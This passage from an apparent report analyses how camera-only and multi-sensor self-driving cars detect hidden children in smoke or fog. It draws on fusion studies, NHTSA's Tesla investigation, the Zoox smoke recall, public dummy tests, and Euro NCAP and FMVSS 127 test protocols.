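| MambaFusion | 85% | 67% |

A specification sheet would list the same two types of sensor for all four cars in this table, but the share they keep without lidar ranges from 2% to 67%.

Smoke usually degrades a sensor without disabling it. Kumar and colleagues blurred parts of the camera images, using patterns taken from dirty lenses, and in separate runs deleted lidar points at random. Blurring the images lowered the score from 35.6 to 20.9 with the camera alone, but only from 68.5 to 65.7 with both sensors. Deleting 90% of the lidar points lowered the combined score to 50.1, compared with 34.1 for lidar alone with the same loss.

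Each sensor therefore compensated well for the other, but the study reports no result with both degraded at once, as happens in smoke. Deleting points at random also imitates smoke poorly, because smoke removes distant echoes first and adds false ones close to the car. *FogDrive* allows a more realistic test because it provides the same scenes with simulated fog in both the camera and lidar data, at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m.

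A degraded camera may even do more harm than a missing one. On a broader score out of 100 that also counts errors in position, size and speed, the retrained SB-BEVFusion got 69.7 with both sensors, 69.6 without the camera and 35.7 in the heaviest simulated fog. Training the network to cope with a missing sensor therefore did not prepare it for fog. Essl and colleagues call this corruption "camera fog" when reporting scores but "fog" when listing the corruptions they tested, so it is unclear whether it also affected the lidar data. If only the images were foggy, the detector would have scored almost twice as high with its camera switched off. If the lidar data were affected too, the drop shows how much a common cause can degrade both sensors.

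The software could choose which sensors to rely on. Fog affects a whole scene, but distance or a partly blocked view may weaken the evidence for only one object. *SARFusion* (2026) therefore describes a detector that assesses the overall conditions and uses the camera, the lidar or both for each possible object. *ModalPatch* (2026) fills in missing data with predictions based on recent sensor data. When sensor data dropped out 30% of the time, this raised mAP by about 11% on average across several detectors. Such predictions could keep track of a child the car had already detected, but they could not reveal one who stepped out after the sensors lost visibility.

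Radar adds little if a car's object detectors barely use it. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulated attacks that removed up to 70% of the radar points from camera-radar systems, and the object detectors were almost unaffected. The study calls this robustness, which is fair if the danger is a hacker interfering with the radar. But it could also mean that the detectors made little use of the radar, in which case radar might not help much when smoke obscures the cameras. Repeating the test with degraded camera images would show which explanation is right.

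### The case for cameras alone

Tesla is the best-known company to rely on cameras alone. One argument for doing so is that signs, lane markings, brake lights and traffic signals are all meant for eyes, and people drive without lidar or radar. Even a car with lidar needs cameras to tell a red light from a green one, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using cameras to read signs and the colours of traffic lights.

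Supporters also argue that conflicting sensors create ambiguity. An ordinary car radar measures height poorly, so a metal sign above the road can return an echo much like a stopped car's. If the car brakes for such echoes, it will brake when the road is clear and may be hit from behind. If its software ignores stationary echoes to prevent this, the radar won't help detect a child standing still. In messages published by Electrek, Elon Musk wrote that Tesla's vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that vision alone would be safer.

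Musk may have been right about the radar and software that Tesla had at the time. *AF-RLIO* gives some support to the general point, because errors in the radar data made two methods less accurate in smoke-free conditions than one that adjusted how much it relied on radar. But that is a reason to use radar selectively, which a car without radar cannot do when fog obscures its cameras.

The last argument for a single type of sensor is that one well-trained channel beats two poor ones. This is possible, since a camera system that missed only 0.05% of hazards would do better than the pair that missed 0.11%. A company that works on one type of sensor can also put all its engineers, computing power and training data into it. But a camera system with an excellent average can still fail completely in smoke, because better training can't restore contrast that is lost before the light reaches the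 lens.

Musk also conceded in the messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that such radars did exist and are now common. So the disagreement is mostly about whether a particular radar is good enough and worth the money. Musk's earlier criticism of lidar, in 2019, was also partly about cost, and Fortune (2025) quotes him complaining about "expensive sensors that are unnecessary".

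### Waymo's case for several sensors

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, answered these arguments in a talk that Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reported in August. Dolgov accepts that humans drive with eyes alone, and thinks cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human performance. A driverless car has to be much safer than that, and Dolgov argues that with weak sensing its safety "flattens out way too early". Each additional nine of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work as the last, so rapid early progress with cameras is weak evidence of where that progress will stop.

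Dolgov gave examples of cameras losing visibility. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera images showed almost nothing, while lidar clearly picked out a pedestrian at the roadside. In another case, the wipers could not remove a tree branch stuck to a Waymo vehicle, so the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. These examples show that a second type of sensor can help, but Waymo chose them, and the dust storm example doesn't show how lidar copes with denser dust or smoke.

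According to Dolgov, the sensors are "not backups to each other", because Waymo combines data from all of them into one view of the world. Earlier in the year, Waymo (2026) said that lidar and radar provide "the necessary redundancy" when a camera's view is limited. A system can combine its sensors' data and still have redundancy, but the BEVFusion results show that such a system may work very well with all its sensors and fail without one. The drive back to the depot is evidence that Waymo's system can cope with a partly blocked view, at least at whatever speed the car was travelling.

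Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports a claim by Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, that the company found visibility far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more of them removed. This is the right comparison, but neither the article nor Waymo's own post gives any figures. Published results from it for smoke, fog and glare would tell outsiders much more than a general statement about 200 million miles.

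The two companies' safety records can't settle the dispute either, because they don't isolate the effect of lidar or radar. Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same 220 million miles, while Electrek puts the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about three times that of human drivers. These figures count different kinds of crash, the companies differ in their software, maps and choice of roads, and Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without a human supervisor in the car.

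A camera-only car could still be safe in smoke if its cameras, even when degraded, always let it recognise the smoke in time to slow down or stop. It would be less useful on a foggy morning, but not necessarily less safe.

### Tesla's radar and the document NHTSA wants explained

Tesla removed the forward radar from its cars in May 2021 and began removing their ultrasonic parking sensors the following year. According to Electrek, Tesla engineers reportedly tried to dissuade Musk, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Simply comparing the crash rates of cars built before and after the radar was removed could not isolate its effect, because Tesla was also changing its driving software and introducing degradation detection.

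In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for better evidence, including any tests in reduced visibility from before or after the switch to cameras alone, and comparisons between versions of the system. It also asks what part each sensor played in detecting hazards from 2020 to 2026. Replaying the same foggy drives through the software with and without radar data would be a good way to measure what radar adds, if Tesla kept suitable recordings.

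In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave the agency earlier in the investigation. NHTSA says the document appears relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system in the conditions of the nine crashes. The agency has requested the emails, meeting notes and test records behind the document, and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

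The document's contents are not public. Electrek thinks it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches hazards the cameras miss. That is plausible, but the title isn't enough to establish it. The document might report a large test, describe a few striking examples or make one team's case for keeping radar. NHTSA's description is stronger evidence because the agency has the document, but NHTSA says only that the document appears relevant, not that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

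In the further crashes that NHTSA found, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar might have helped, because vehicles return strong radar echoes, but the car would have braked only if its software responded to the echo when the cameras showed nothing.

### The Zoox smoke recall

The robotaxi that drove into a smoke-covered fire scene on 20 June 2026 belonged to a fleet with several types of sensor. TNW's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas. Zoox's brochure *The robotaxi designed around you* lists cameras, radars and lidars with overlapping views in every direction. Scale adds long-wave infrared (thermal) cameras, which the camera maker FLIR announced it would supply. The recall report doesn't list the sensors on the vehicle involved, but the vehicle probably had radar and thermal cameras, both of which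 smoke affects much less than ordinary cameras.

Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026) describes identical sensor pods at the vehicle's four corners, arranged so that at least two cover every area around it. If mud covers one pod or a fault disables it, another still covers the same area. This overlap helps much less in smoke, which degrades the same types of sensor in both pods.

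Zoox left the field for the cause of the defect blank in the NHTSA recall report. Zoox says it investigated the root cause and discussed it with the agency, so it may well know more than it has published. According to the report, the new software enhances an "existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so the old software had some such function, but it was not enough on 20 June.

Zoox fixed the problem with software, so it evidently believed that the existing sensors could supply enough information. That doesn't show that the sensors worked well in the smoke. The cameras and lidar may have given a clear sign of smoke that the software failed to recognise, or the software may have recognised the smoke but had no suitable rule for stopping. The sensor data may also have been ambiguous, and Zoox may have lowered a threshold to make the vehicle more cautious. NHTSA's recall letter,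 *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), says the software "may fail to detect heavy smoke", which suggests that the problem was in detection. But the letter summarises the recall and doesn't report the findings of a separate investigation.

The event doesn't show that radar failed either. Because radar waves pass through smoke, a working radar might have shown an open lane and given the vehicle no reason to stop. Radar alone is therefore poor at detecting smoke, but it can help reveal smoke when used with cameras and lidar, because their data get worse while the radar data hardly change. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a review, describes a method that detects lidar degradation by checking how well the lidar and radar points overlap, and then relies on radar echoes from stationary objects.

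Zoox first strengthened its operating measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires. These measures could protect a vehicle regardless of what its sensors detect, but only once Zoox knows about the fire. Zoox then released the new software to all 105 vehicles on 15 July, 25 days after the event. The recall report gives no test results, so readers cannot tell from it how dense the smoke must be before a vehicle reacts or how far away the vehicle stops.

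### NHTSA's letter on emergency scenes

In a letter dated 8 July to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. It said some of the cars had driven into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It told developers to work on the problem immediately and planned to hear their solutions by the end of the month.

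Zoox's safety committee decided on the recall on 7 July, the day before this letter, although TNW presents the recall as following directly from it. Regulatory pressure may still have played a part, because Zoox had reported the event to NHTSA on 25 June and was already discussing it with the agency.

Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) says Waymo was clearly the letter's main target, although its cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (Shepardson, 2026) cites local media reports that a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked a route fire trucks were using to reach a burning apartment building. A car might detect every fire truck and still not determine that it has to get out of the way, and another type of sensor would not solve that problem.

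## Public tests with child dummies and what they showed

Carmakers publish little about how their systems respond to hidden children, so video makers, campaigners and a Chinese car website have staged their own tests with child-sized dummies. Nobody appears to have published a dated, first-hand account of a test in which smoke hid the dummy. The closest documented test used artificial fog and appeared in a March 2025 YouTube video by Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer.

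### Mark Rober's fog, water and painted wall

Rober (2025), in *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?*, compared his own Tesla Model Y with a car that had lidar. CleanTechnica's *Lidar vs. Cameras = A Giant Fail For Tesla* (2025) identifies the second car as a Lexus with a sensor from Luminar, which supplies lidars to carmakers. The Tesla relied on cameras and used Autopilot, which is simpler than FSD and works mainly as cruise control with lane keeping. The table combines the Tesla's results from Jalopnik's *Tesla's Alleged Self-Driving Tech Defeated By YouTuber With Cartoon-Style Foam Wall* and SlashGear's *Tesla Goes Up Against A Road Runner-Style Painted Wall*.

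| Hazard | Tesla's mode | Result for the Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy standing in a clear road | Automatic emergency braking only | Hit the dummy |
| Dummy standing in a clear road | Autopilot | Stopped |
| Dummy "running" out from behind a car | Autopilot | Stopped |
| Dummy behind artificial fog | Autopilot | Hit the dummy |
| Dummy behind heavy falling water | Autopilot | Hit the dummy |
| Dummy in front of dazzling lights | Autopilot | Stopped just in time |
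| Foam wall painted to look like the road | Autopilot | Drove through the wall |

The Lexus stopped for the standing and running dummies. It also stopped in all three tests that the Tesla failed on Autopilot. Rober drove the Tesla towards the standing dummy and the wall at 40 mph (64 km/h).

Autopilot stopped for the same dummy on a clear road, so its later failures probably came from the fog and water, not from an inability to recognise a dummy. In the fog, it didn't detect the dummy in time or slow down enough for the poor visibility. The video can't show whether the software detected the fog and carried on anyway; the car's logs would be needed to determine that.

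Neither Jalopnik nor SlashGear gives a visibility reading for the fog, but its density can be roughly estimated from the Lexus's stop. With the half-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier, a car at 40 mph needs about 29 m to stop, so the lidar must have detected the dummy from at least that far away. A lidar like the one Smith and colleagues describe could do this only if the fog let through at least 13% of the light in each direction, or 5% if the dummy wore pale clothes. In a camera image taken through the same fog, the dummy would have kept the same share of its contrast. In the indoor fog tests by Fadl and colleagues, standard detectors found a dummy with about 5% of its contrast left, although it was only 10 m away. The Tesla's cameras may therefore have had some usable information despite the fog. This estimate assumes that both cars drove at 40 mph through equally dense fog,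 but artificial fog can thin or thicken within a minute.

It is also unclear whether the lidar-equipped Lexus braked for the dummy or for the water. Jalopnik reports that the falling water at first hid the dummy from the lidar, which then detected it in time. But lidar can pick up echoes from water or fog. A run with water and no dummy would have shown whether water alone made the car brake, and neither Jalopnik nor SlashGear describes one.

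Comparing the two cars can't isolate the effect of lidar either, because they also had different software and brakes. Luminar, which supplied the lidar-equipped car, had an interest in the result, and CleanTechnica notes that someone from the company took part. Its logo appears throughout the video, which led critics to ask whether it had paid Rober. Even without a payment, a company that helps run a test can make sure its product is well prepared, and nobody from Tesla was there to do the same.

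The painted wall attracted the most attention, but it is the least relevant to hidden children because it involves no obscurant and no person behind an obstacle. It exposes a weakness in how camera systems judge depth. A camera system has to work out distance from images, so a good enough picture of a road can fool it, while a lidar measures the distance to the foam wall directly. Jalopnik concedes that drivers will probably never meet such a wall.

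### Objections to the video and the repeat tests

Tesla supporters objected that Rober had used Autopilot, not FSD. Andrew Hawkins replied in The Verge that FSD could have made the same mistake. NHTSA's investigation supports him on fog, because the agency has linked FSD to crashes in fog, glare and dust. But the video tested only Autopilot, so it can't show what FSD would have done. Jalopnik dismissed the objection, arguing that more software can't overcome the limits of cameras. That goes too far, because software could have slowed the car for the fog without detecting the dummy.

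Tesla North's *Busted* (2025) also pointed out that in Rober's uncut footage, Autopilot disengages 17 frames before the car hits the wall. Rober wrote that he didn't know why and that his feet weren't touching the pedals. Some viewers took the disengagement as a sign that he had staged the crash, while Electrek accused Tesla of designing Autopilot to switch off just before impact.

Neither theory explains why the car didn't brake. At 24 or 30 frames a second, 17 frames last 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, in which a car doing 42 mph covers 11 to 13 m. The car needed about 31 m to stop, so it was already too late to stop when Autopilot disengaged. Disengaging that late wouldn't hide a crash from NHTSA, at least under the rule in its July 2026 letter, which counts crashes if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash.

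Viewers also noticed that Rober engaged Autopilot at 39 mph in the published video but at 42 mph, and much later, in the uncut footage, so he must have filmed at least two takes. Hawkins considers this normal for a YouTube video, and it is, but a test report would have to say how many takes there were and whether the Tesla stopped in any of them. Engaging Autopilot later also gives it less time to react.

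Tesla owners soon repeated the painted-wall test with FSD. An older Model Y running version 12 of the software did not stop for the wall, while a Cybertruck running version 13 did. The Cybertruck also had newer cameras and a newer computer, so the software may not explain the whole difference. Neither repeat involved fog, so they do not show how FSD would have done in the fog run, which is the most relevant to smoke.

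### The Dawn Project's track test of 2022

The Dawn Project, a campaign group that wants regulators to ban FSD, published a simpler test in August 2022. Its founder and funder, Dan O'Dowd, ran for the US Senate that year solely on banning FSD. Dnistran (2025) notes in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* that O'Dowd is also chief executive of Green Hills Software, which sells software to car brands. A ban could therefore benefit his company.

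According to IoT World Today (2022), a professional test driver did the runs on 21 June at the Willow Springs racetrack in California. The car was a 2019 Tesla Model 3, and WhichCar reported that it was running an FSD beta version released that month. It repeatedly hit a stationary child-sized dummy in the middle of the track. Nothing hid the dummy, so the runs did not test how the car handles occlusion or smoke. If FSD was engaged, though, the result was worse for Tesla than a failure in fog, because the cameras had a clear view.

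Fortune's *Elon Musk lawyers order Dawn Project to remove damaging Tesla self-driving video* (2022) describes a letter in which Tesla's lawyers called the footage defamatory, said it misrepresented the system and demanded its removal. Tesla fans argued that the driver had never engaged FSD, and the Dawn Project answered with a sworn statement that the driver had. Data from the car could have settled the dispute, but the video could not, because its resolution was too low to read the car's screen easily.

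Torque News' *It turns out Tesla's FSD does not run children* (2022) describes a Tesla owner's attempt to repeat the test. The car did not move when a child mannequin was close in front of it. When the mannequin was further away, the car crept forward and stopped, and at a greater distance still, it steered around the mannequin. These drives suggest that FSD could recognise a child-sized dummy, but they are much weaker evidence that it could stop for one at speed, because the car started close to the dummy each time. Stumpf (2022), in *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin*, also reports mixed results from other people who repeated the test.

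### The school bus test of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Dawn Project tested a newer Tesla on a quiet street in Austin, Texas, shortly before Tesla launched its robotaxis in the city. It worked with ResistAustin and Tesla Takedown, two groups that protest against Tesla and Musk. In its press release, The Dawn Project (2025) called for a boycott of Tesla.

The Austin Chronicle reports that Arthur Maltin, the Dawn Project's coordinator, borrowed a Model Y through Tesla's 48-hour test-drive scheme. He sat in the driver's seat without touching the brakes or the wheel while FSD (Supervised), version 13.2.9, drove past a rented school bus. The bus was on the Tesla's left, with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. As the Tesla passed the bus, a child-sized dummy came out from behind a parked car, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Phantom Braking & Pedestrian Safety Concerns Continue*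 (2025). Dnistran puts the car's speed at about 20 mph, and Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla's First Robotaxis Safe For U.S. Roads?* (2025) puts it at 25 mph.

The Dawn Project says the car hit the dummy in all eight runs, and the Chronicle's reporter also counted eight dummies. NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* reports six runs, all failures. The simplest explanation is that its reporter saw only some of the runs.

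The press accounts seem to disagree about whether the car braked:

| Account | What the car did |
|---|---|
| NewsNation | Passed the bus at full speed, ran over the dummy and drove off |
| The Austin Chronicle | Did not slow for the bus, hit the dummy, paused for a few seconds and drove on |
| A witness in Streetsblog USA | Hit the dummy, "kind of stopped", then kept going |
| Dnistran, describing the video | Braked to a full stop, but too late to avoid the dummy |
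| CleanTechnica, describing the video | Braked too late, hit the dummy, stopped and drove on |

These accounts are mostly consistent if NewsNation's "full speed" refers to the car passing the bus. The two articles that describe the footage both report that the car braked for the dummy, and most of the others mention a stop. The Tesla therefore most likely passed the bus without stopping, braked late for the dummy, hit it, stopped briefly and drove on over it. None of the accounts gives an impact speed, so it is unclear how much the car had slowed when it hit the dummy.

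Some people who watched the video replied that a human driver would have hit the dummy too. That depends on how far ahead the dummy was when it appeared, which none of the accounts reports. At 20 mph, a car that starts braking after half a second needs about 9.5 m to stop, while a driver who takes one and a half seconds to react needs about 18 m. If the dummy appeared 8 m ahead, neither could have stopped in time. If it appeared 15 m ahead, a system that reacts in half a second should have stopped in time, but many human drivers would not have.

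The missing distance could also explain why this Tesla failed and Rober's stopped for a dummy that came out from behind a car. If Rober was again driving at 40 mph, his dummy must have appeared at least 29 m ahead, more than a second and a half before the car would have reached it. The two results therefore don't show that newer software made Teslas worse at stopping for a dummy that comes out of hiding.

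Critics reply that the car should never have reached the dummy, because the law required it to stop for the bus. Streetsblog USA reported that the bus was a few hundred yards away when its lights began to flash. At 25 mph, the car would take 16 seconds to travel even 200 yards (183 m), and it could stop in little more than the distance it covered in one second. CleanTechnica accepts that a human driver would probably have hit a child who dashed out, but says this doesn't excuse passing the bus.

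The counter-reply is convincing, but it makes the test mainly about how the car responds to a large, brightly lit bus in plain view, not about hidden obstacles. Eight runs with the bus and no dummy would have revealed the main failure just as well. The bus was also a warning that children might be nearby, and a car that responds to that warning can slow down before any child appears, as OnCue's Anticipatory tests require.

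Maltin and O'Dowd gave NewsNation different explanations of why the car ignored the bus. Maltin said Tesla had not programmed FSD to stop at a school bus's stop sign. O'Dowd said the cars "do not know that is a bus". ISO would class a missing rule as an insufficiency of specification and a failure to recognise the bus as a limit of capability. The two faults need different remedies, but the test runs can't show which explanation is right.

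Other viewers suggested that FSD might recognise that a dummy isn't a real child. Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* gives some evidence against this. It describes a Dawn Project video in which the same version of FSD classified the dummy as a pedestrian and hit it without slowing down. The video probably shows an earlier run, since Jalopnik says O'Dowd was driving and doesn't mention any braking. If the article is accurate, FSD failed after detecting the dummy in that run, so lidar or radar would not have fixed the problem.

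The Dawn Project also cites a real collision in March 2023, when a Tesla hit a student getting off a school bus in North Carolina and broke the student's neck and leg. The group states as fact that the car was driving itself, but Jalopnik reported that investigators suspected Autopilot or FSD might have been engaged.

The car hit the dummy in all eight runs, so the result was not a fluke, although a true failure rate as low as about 70% could still produce eight hits in a row. The runs covered only one car, one street and one way of moving the dummy. It was unclear whether the result also applied to Tesla's robotaxis. NewsNation reported that Musk had said they would use different software, while Dnistran reported that he had described their software as the same as in any new Model Y.

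### The Chinese comparison of July 2025

The largest public comparison came from Dongchedi, also known as Dcar, a car website owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Dongchedi and the state broadcaster CCTV tested driver-assistance systems from more than 20 brands, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025). Dongchedi said the project was meant to teach the public about the limits of driver assistance. In *A Chinese real world self driving test* (2025), Electrek welcomed it as an independent test with other cars driving nearby, which neither Rober nor the Dawn Project had provided.

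Two of Dongchedi's test scenarios are relevant to hidden or poorly visible hazards. iChongqing reports that 58% of the cars stopped safely when a child dummy ran into the road, and that 47% avoided danger at roadworks involving a truck on a highway at night. Dongchedi tested 26 cars in urban scenarios and 36 on the highway, so these percentages probably represent 15 of 26 cars with the child and 17 of 36 at the roadworks.

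Supercar Blondie's *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations* (2025) reports 234 urban runs. With 26 cars and nine scenarios, that means each car attempted each scenario once. The pass rate for the child scenario is therefore some evidence about the group of cars but very little about any single model, because a car that narrowly hit the dummy might have stopped on a second attempt.

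Tesla did well overall using only cameras, though many competitors had lidar. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* (2025) ranks it first in the urban test too, though "not without issue". The Model X passed eight of the nine urban scenarios and the Model 3 passed five. These totals don't show which car stopped for the child. The gap between two camera-only cars from the same maker suggests that chance, or differences in hardware and software, can matter as much as the choice of sensors.

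Supporters of camera-only driving can fairly cite the Chinese results as evidence that lidar doesn't guarantee good driving. In clear air, a lidar and a good camera can both detect a child who runs into the road, and the outcome depends on how quickly the software reacts and how fast the car was going. The results don't contradict Rober's fog run, because neither the child scenario nor the roadworks involved fog or smoke. Darkness is a poor substitute for fog, because headlights help far more on a clear night.

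### Weaknesses in the test designs

Most of these testers reported only one run for each car and condition. The Dawn Project reported eight runs in Austin, but they all repeated the same scene. A car that fails every time on one street may pass on another where the parked cars are further from its path.

The Austin test also lacked an unobstructed comparison. A few runs with the dummy in plain view and no bus would have shown whether the car could stop for that dummy at all. Rober included such a run, which is the best feature of his design.

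None of the published accounts gives a measured density for Rober's fog or water. Without the fog's meteorological optical range (MOR), nobody can repeat the fog run or compare it with the ranges reported by Fadl and colleagues and by Ritter. Drivers also can't tell whether the fog was like ordinary morning mist or far thicker than anything on a public road. Results in artificial fog may not carry over to real smoke.

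Whoever decides when the dummy moves can largely decide the result. At 25 mph, a car with a half-second delay needs about 13 m to stop, so a tester can produce a failure by pulling the dummy out 10 m ahead of the car, or a pass by doing it at 30 m. Official track tests limit this control by fixing the timing in advance. Informal testers could address the problem almost as well by publishing the distance at which the dummy came into view.

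Testers with a stake in the result can also choose what to publish. A campaign for a ban gains nothing from a video of a Tesla stopping, and a Tesla fan has little reason to post a failure, so the videos can't be used to estimate how often a system fails. Whatever the tester's motives, a single genuine failure is still enough to disprove a sweeping claim, such as Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions". To confirm that a failure is genuine, outsiders need uncut footage of every run and the car's own data on which mode was active, when it detected the dummy and when it began to brake.

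## What official track tests and approval rules require

Rating programmes and regulators also drive cars at hidden child dummies, but they publish the layout, speeds and timing in advance. Different cars therefore face the same dummy with the same amount of warning, which the public tests could not guarantee. The official tests take place in clear air, however, and official bodies mostly rely on manufacturers for evidence about fog and smoke.

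### Euro NCAP's hidden child

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes a hidden-child test called Car-to-Pedestrian Nearside Child Obstructed (CPNCO). The test car drives straight past two parked cars, and a child dummy about 1.15 m tall crosses the road just beyond them. The parked car next to the dummy's path is a small family car and the one behind it is a small SUV, both dark. The dummy moves at 5 km/h, an adult's walking pace, although Euro NCAP describes the child as running.

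In Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the test car passes the parked cars with a gap of 1 m, and the dummy crosses 1 m in front of the nearer one. The dummy starts 4 m from the middle of the test car's path and reaches full speed within the first metre.

The laboratory times the dummy so that a car that doesn't brake would hit it a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way across the car's front, measured from the side the dummy comes from. It can do this at car speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The point of impact largely determines how much warning the car gets. If the car is 1.8 m wide, its sensors get a clear view when the dummy is about 2 m from the middle of the car's path. That leaves roughly 1.1 s before an impact at the quarter point, 1.4 s at the middle and 1.8 s at three-quarters. By the stopping formula used earlier, a car could avoid the dummy at speeds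 up to about 35 km/h in the first case, 54 km/h in the second and any tested speed in the third.

Euro NCAP runs the test by day and by night. At night the car uses dipped headlights, and street lights illuminate the track.

The laboratory holds the car at the test speed until its safety system intervenes. The test therefore measures how well the car reacts once the child appears, not whether it would have approached the parked cars slowly. A planner that slows in case pedestrians are hidden scores no better, although in simulations by Luo and colleagues, slowing early prevented more collisions than braking harder.

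A car can hit the dummy and still score points. In a 60 km/h run it earns full credit for avoiding contact, three-quarters for an impact at up to 10 km/h, half at up to 20 km/h and a quarter at up to 30 km/h. The manufacturer predicts the result for each of 36 combinations of speed, impact point and light. The laboratory then checks up to ten, chosen at random from those predicted to earn some credit.

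The manufacturer can make these predictions without supplying evidence, but it risks losing points if they are wrong. Three of the five daytime checks come from the standard range, which carries most of the points. If two of those three fail, a manufacturer that supplied no simulation evidence loses all its daytime points for the standard range. The same rule applies at night. The hidden-child scenario is worth 2.5 of the 60 points for frontal collisions, so a car can fail it completely and still do well in that part of the rating.

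### The American rule and the insurers' test

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. It is a legal requirement, so a car can't make up for failing it with high scores on other tests. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the standard requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The system must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h).

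The standard's hidden-child test resembles Euro NCAP's. A child dummy crosses at 5 km/h from behind parked vehicles while the test car approaches at 10 to 50 km/h. The car must avoid any contact. The test takes place only in daylight, and the standard rules out testing in rain or snow, or when fog, smoke or ash affects visibility.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, introduced a similar daytime test in 2019. Its later night-time test uses only adult dummies in plain view.

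| Test | Hidden target | Car speed | Light | Weather | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP's CPNCO | Child at 5 km/h, behind a small car and an SUV | 10–60 km/h | Day, and night with street lights | Dry, visibility above 1 km | Full credit for no contact, part credit for a slower impact |
| FMVSS 127 | Child at 5 km/h, behind parked vehicles | 10–50 km/h | Day | No rain, snow, fog or smoke | No contact |
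| IIHS | Child at 5 km/h, behind parked cars | 20 and 40 km/h | Day | Dry | Credit for speed lost before impact |

Carmakers are still contesting the American rule. In November 2024 NHTSA corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test and clarified other parts of the standard, but left it largely unchanged. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, then asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The group's president, John Bozzella, had argued that it would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. NHTSA estimated the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

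The court paused the case in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years, which would move the main deadline to September 2031. The 2029 deadline still applied when Harris and colleagues published their account on 22 April 2026.

### What Euro NCAP's 2026 changes added

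Euro NCAP's weather limits exclude the conditions in NHTSA's Tesla investigation. Laboratories test on a dry surface, with no rain or snow and visibility above 1 km. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km, so laboratories couldn't test in even light fog. In direct sunlight, they may not drive towards or away from the sun, which keeps low sun out of the cameras. The protocol doesn't mention smoke, although thick smoke would breach the visibility limit.

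In 2026 Euro NCAP added "robustness layers", controlled changes to a standard scenario. The child may move 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, start a metre closer to the car's path, or cross at an angle. A human driver may also take over from the robots shortly before the encounter. The laboratory picks one change at random for each scenario and applies it to the standard checks.

The test is much harder with the faster child, who moves at 8 km/h and is in view for only about 0.9 s before an impact in the middle of the car's front. That is long enough for a car travelling at up to about 23 km/h to avoid a collision. Euro NCAP therefore asks only that the car stay out of the lowest scoring band.

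Three published variants change how the parked cars hide the child. In the first, the child starts a metre closer, and in the second, the child emerges between the two cars. The third puts the SUV next to the child's path, which is probably harder for the sensors because a child's head can show over the bonnet of a small car before the rest of the body does. Laboratories run these variants only if Euro NCAP's secretariat asks for them.

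For the bad weather and low sun layers, the manufacturer submits evidence using Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) instead of having a laboratory test them. To claim that its system works for pedestrians in adverse weather, the manufacturer must supply at least three video clips of three to five seconds each in which the system recognises a pedestrian. The clips don't have to show the car braking, but the manufacturer declares that its strategy for avoiding collisions stays the same in those conditions.

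Rain, fog and dirty sensors belong to one layer, so three clips of rain might be enough to cover it. The form has an entry for how much of the driving was on wet or snowy roads, but none for visibility. So a manufacturer could report success "in fog" without saying whether the camera could see 500 m or 30 m. NHTSA asked Tesla for this information.

Euro NCAP accepts some loss of performance if the function remains at least partly available and the manufacturer can justify the loss. It uses the manufacturer's submission to judge whether the company made reasonable efforts to validate the system, and does not compare figures between companies. This is a sensible way to start collecting evidence, but buyers can't use it to tell which car copes better with fog.

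The reward is also very small. Under Euro NCAP's scoring formula, a manufacturer that claims the adverse-weather layer for the hidden child earns 0.025 of the 60 frontal-collision points, and one that claims it in every frontal scenario earns about 0.75. This part of the rating gives manufacturers almost no incentive to fit radar or a thermal camera for foggy roads.

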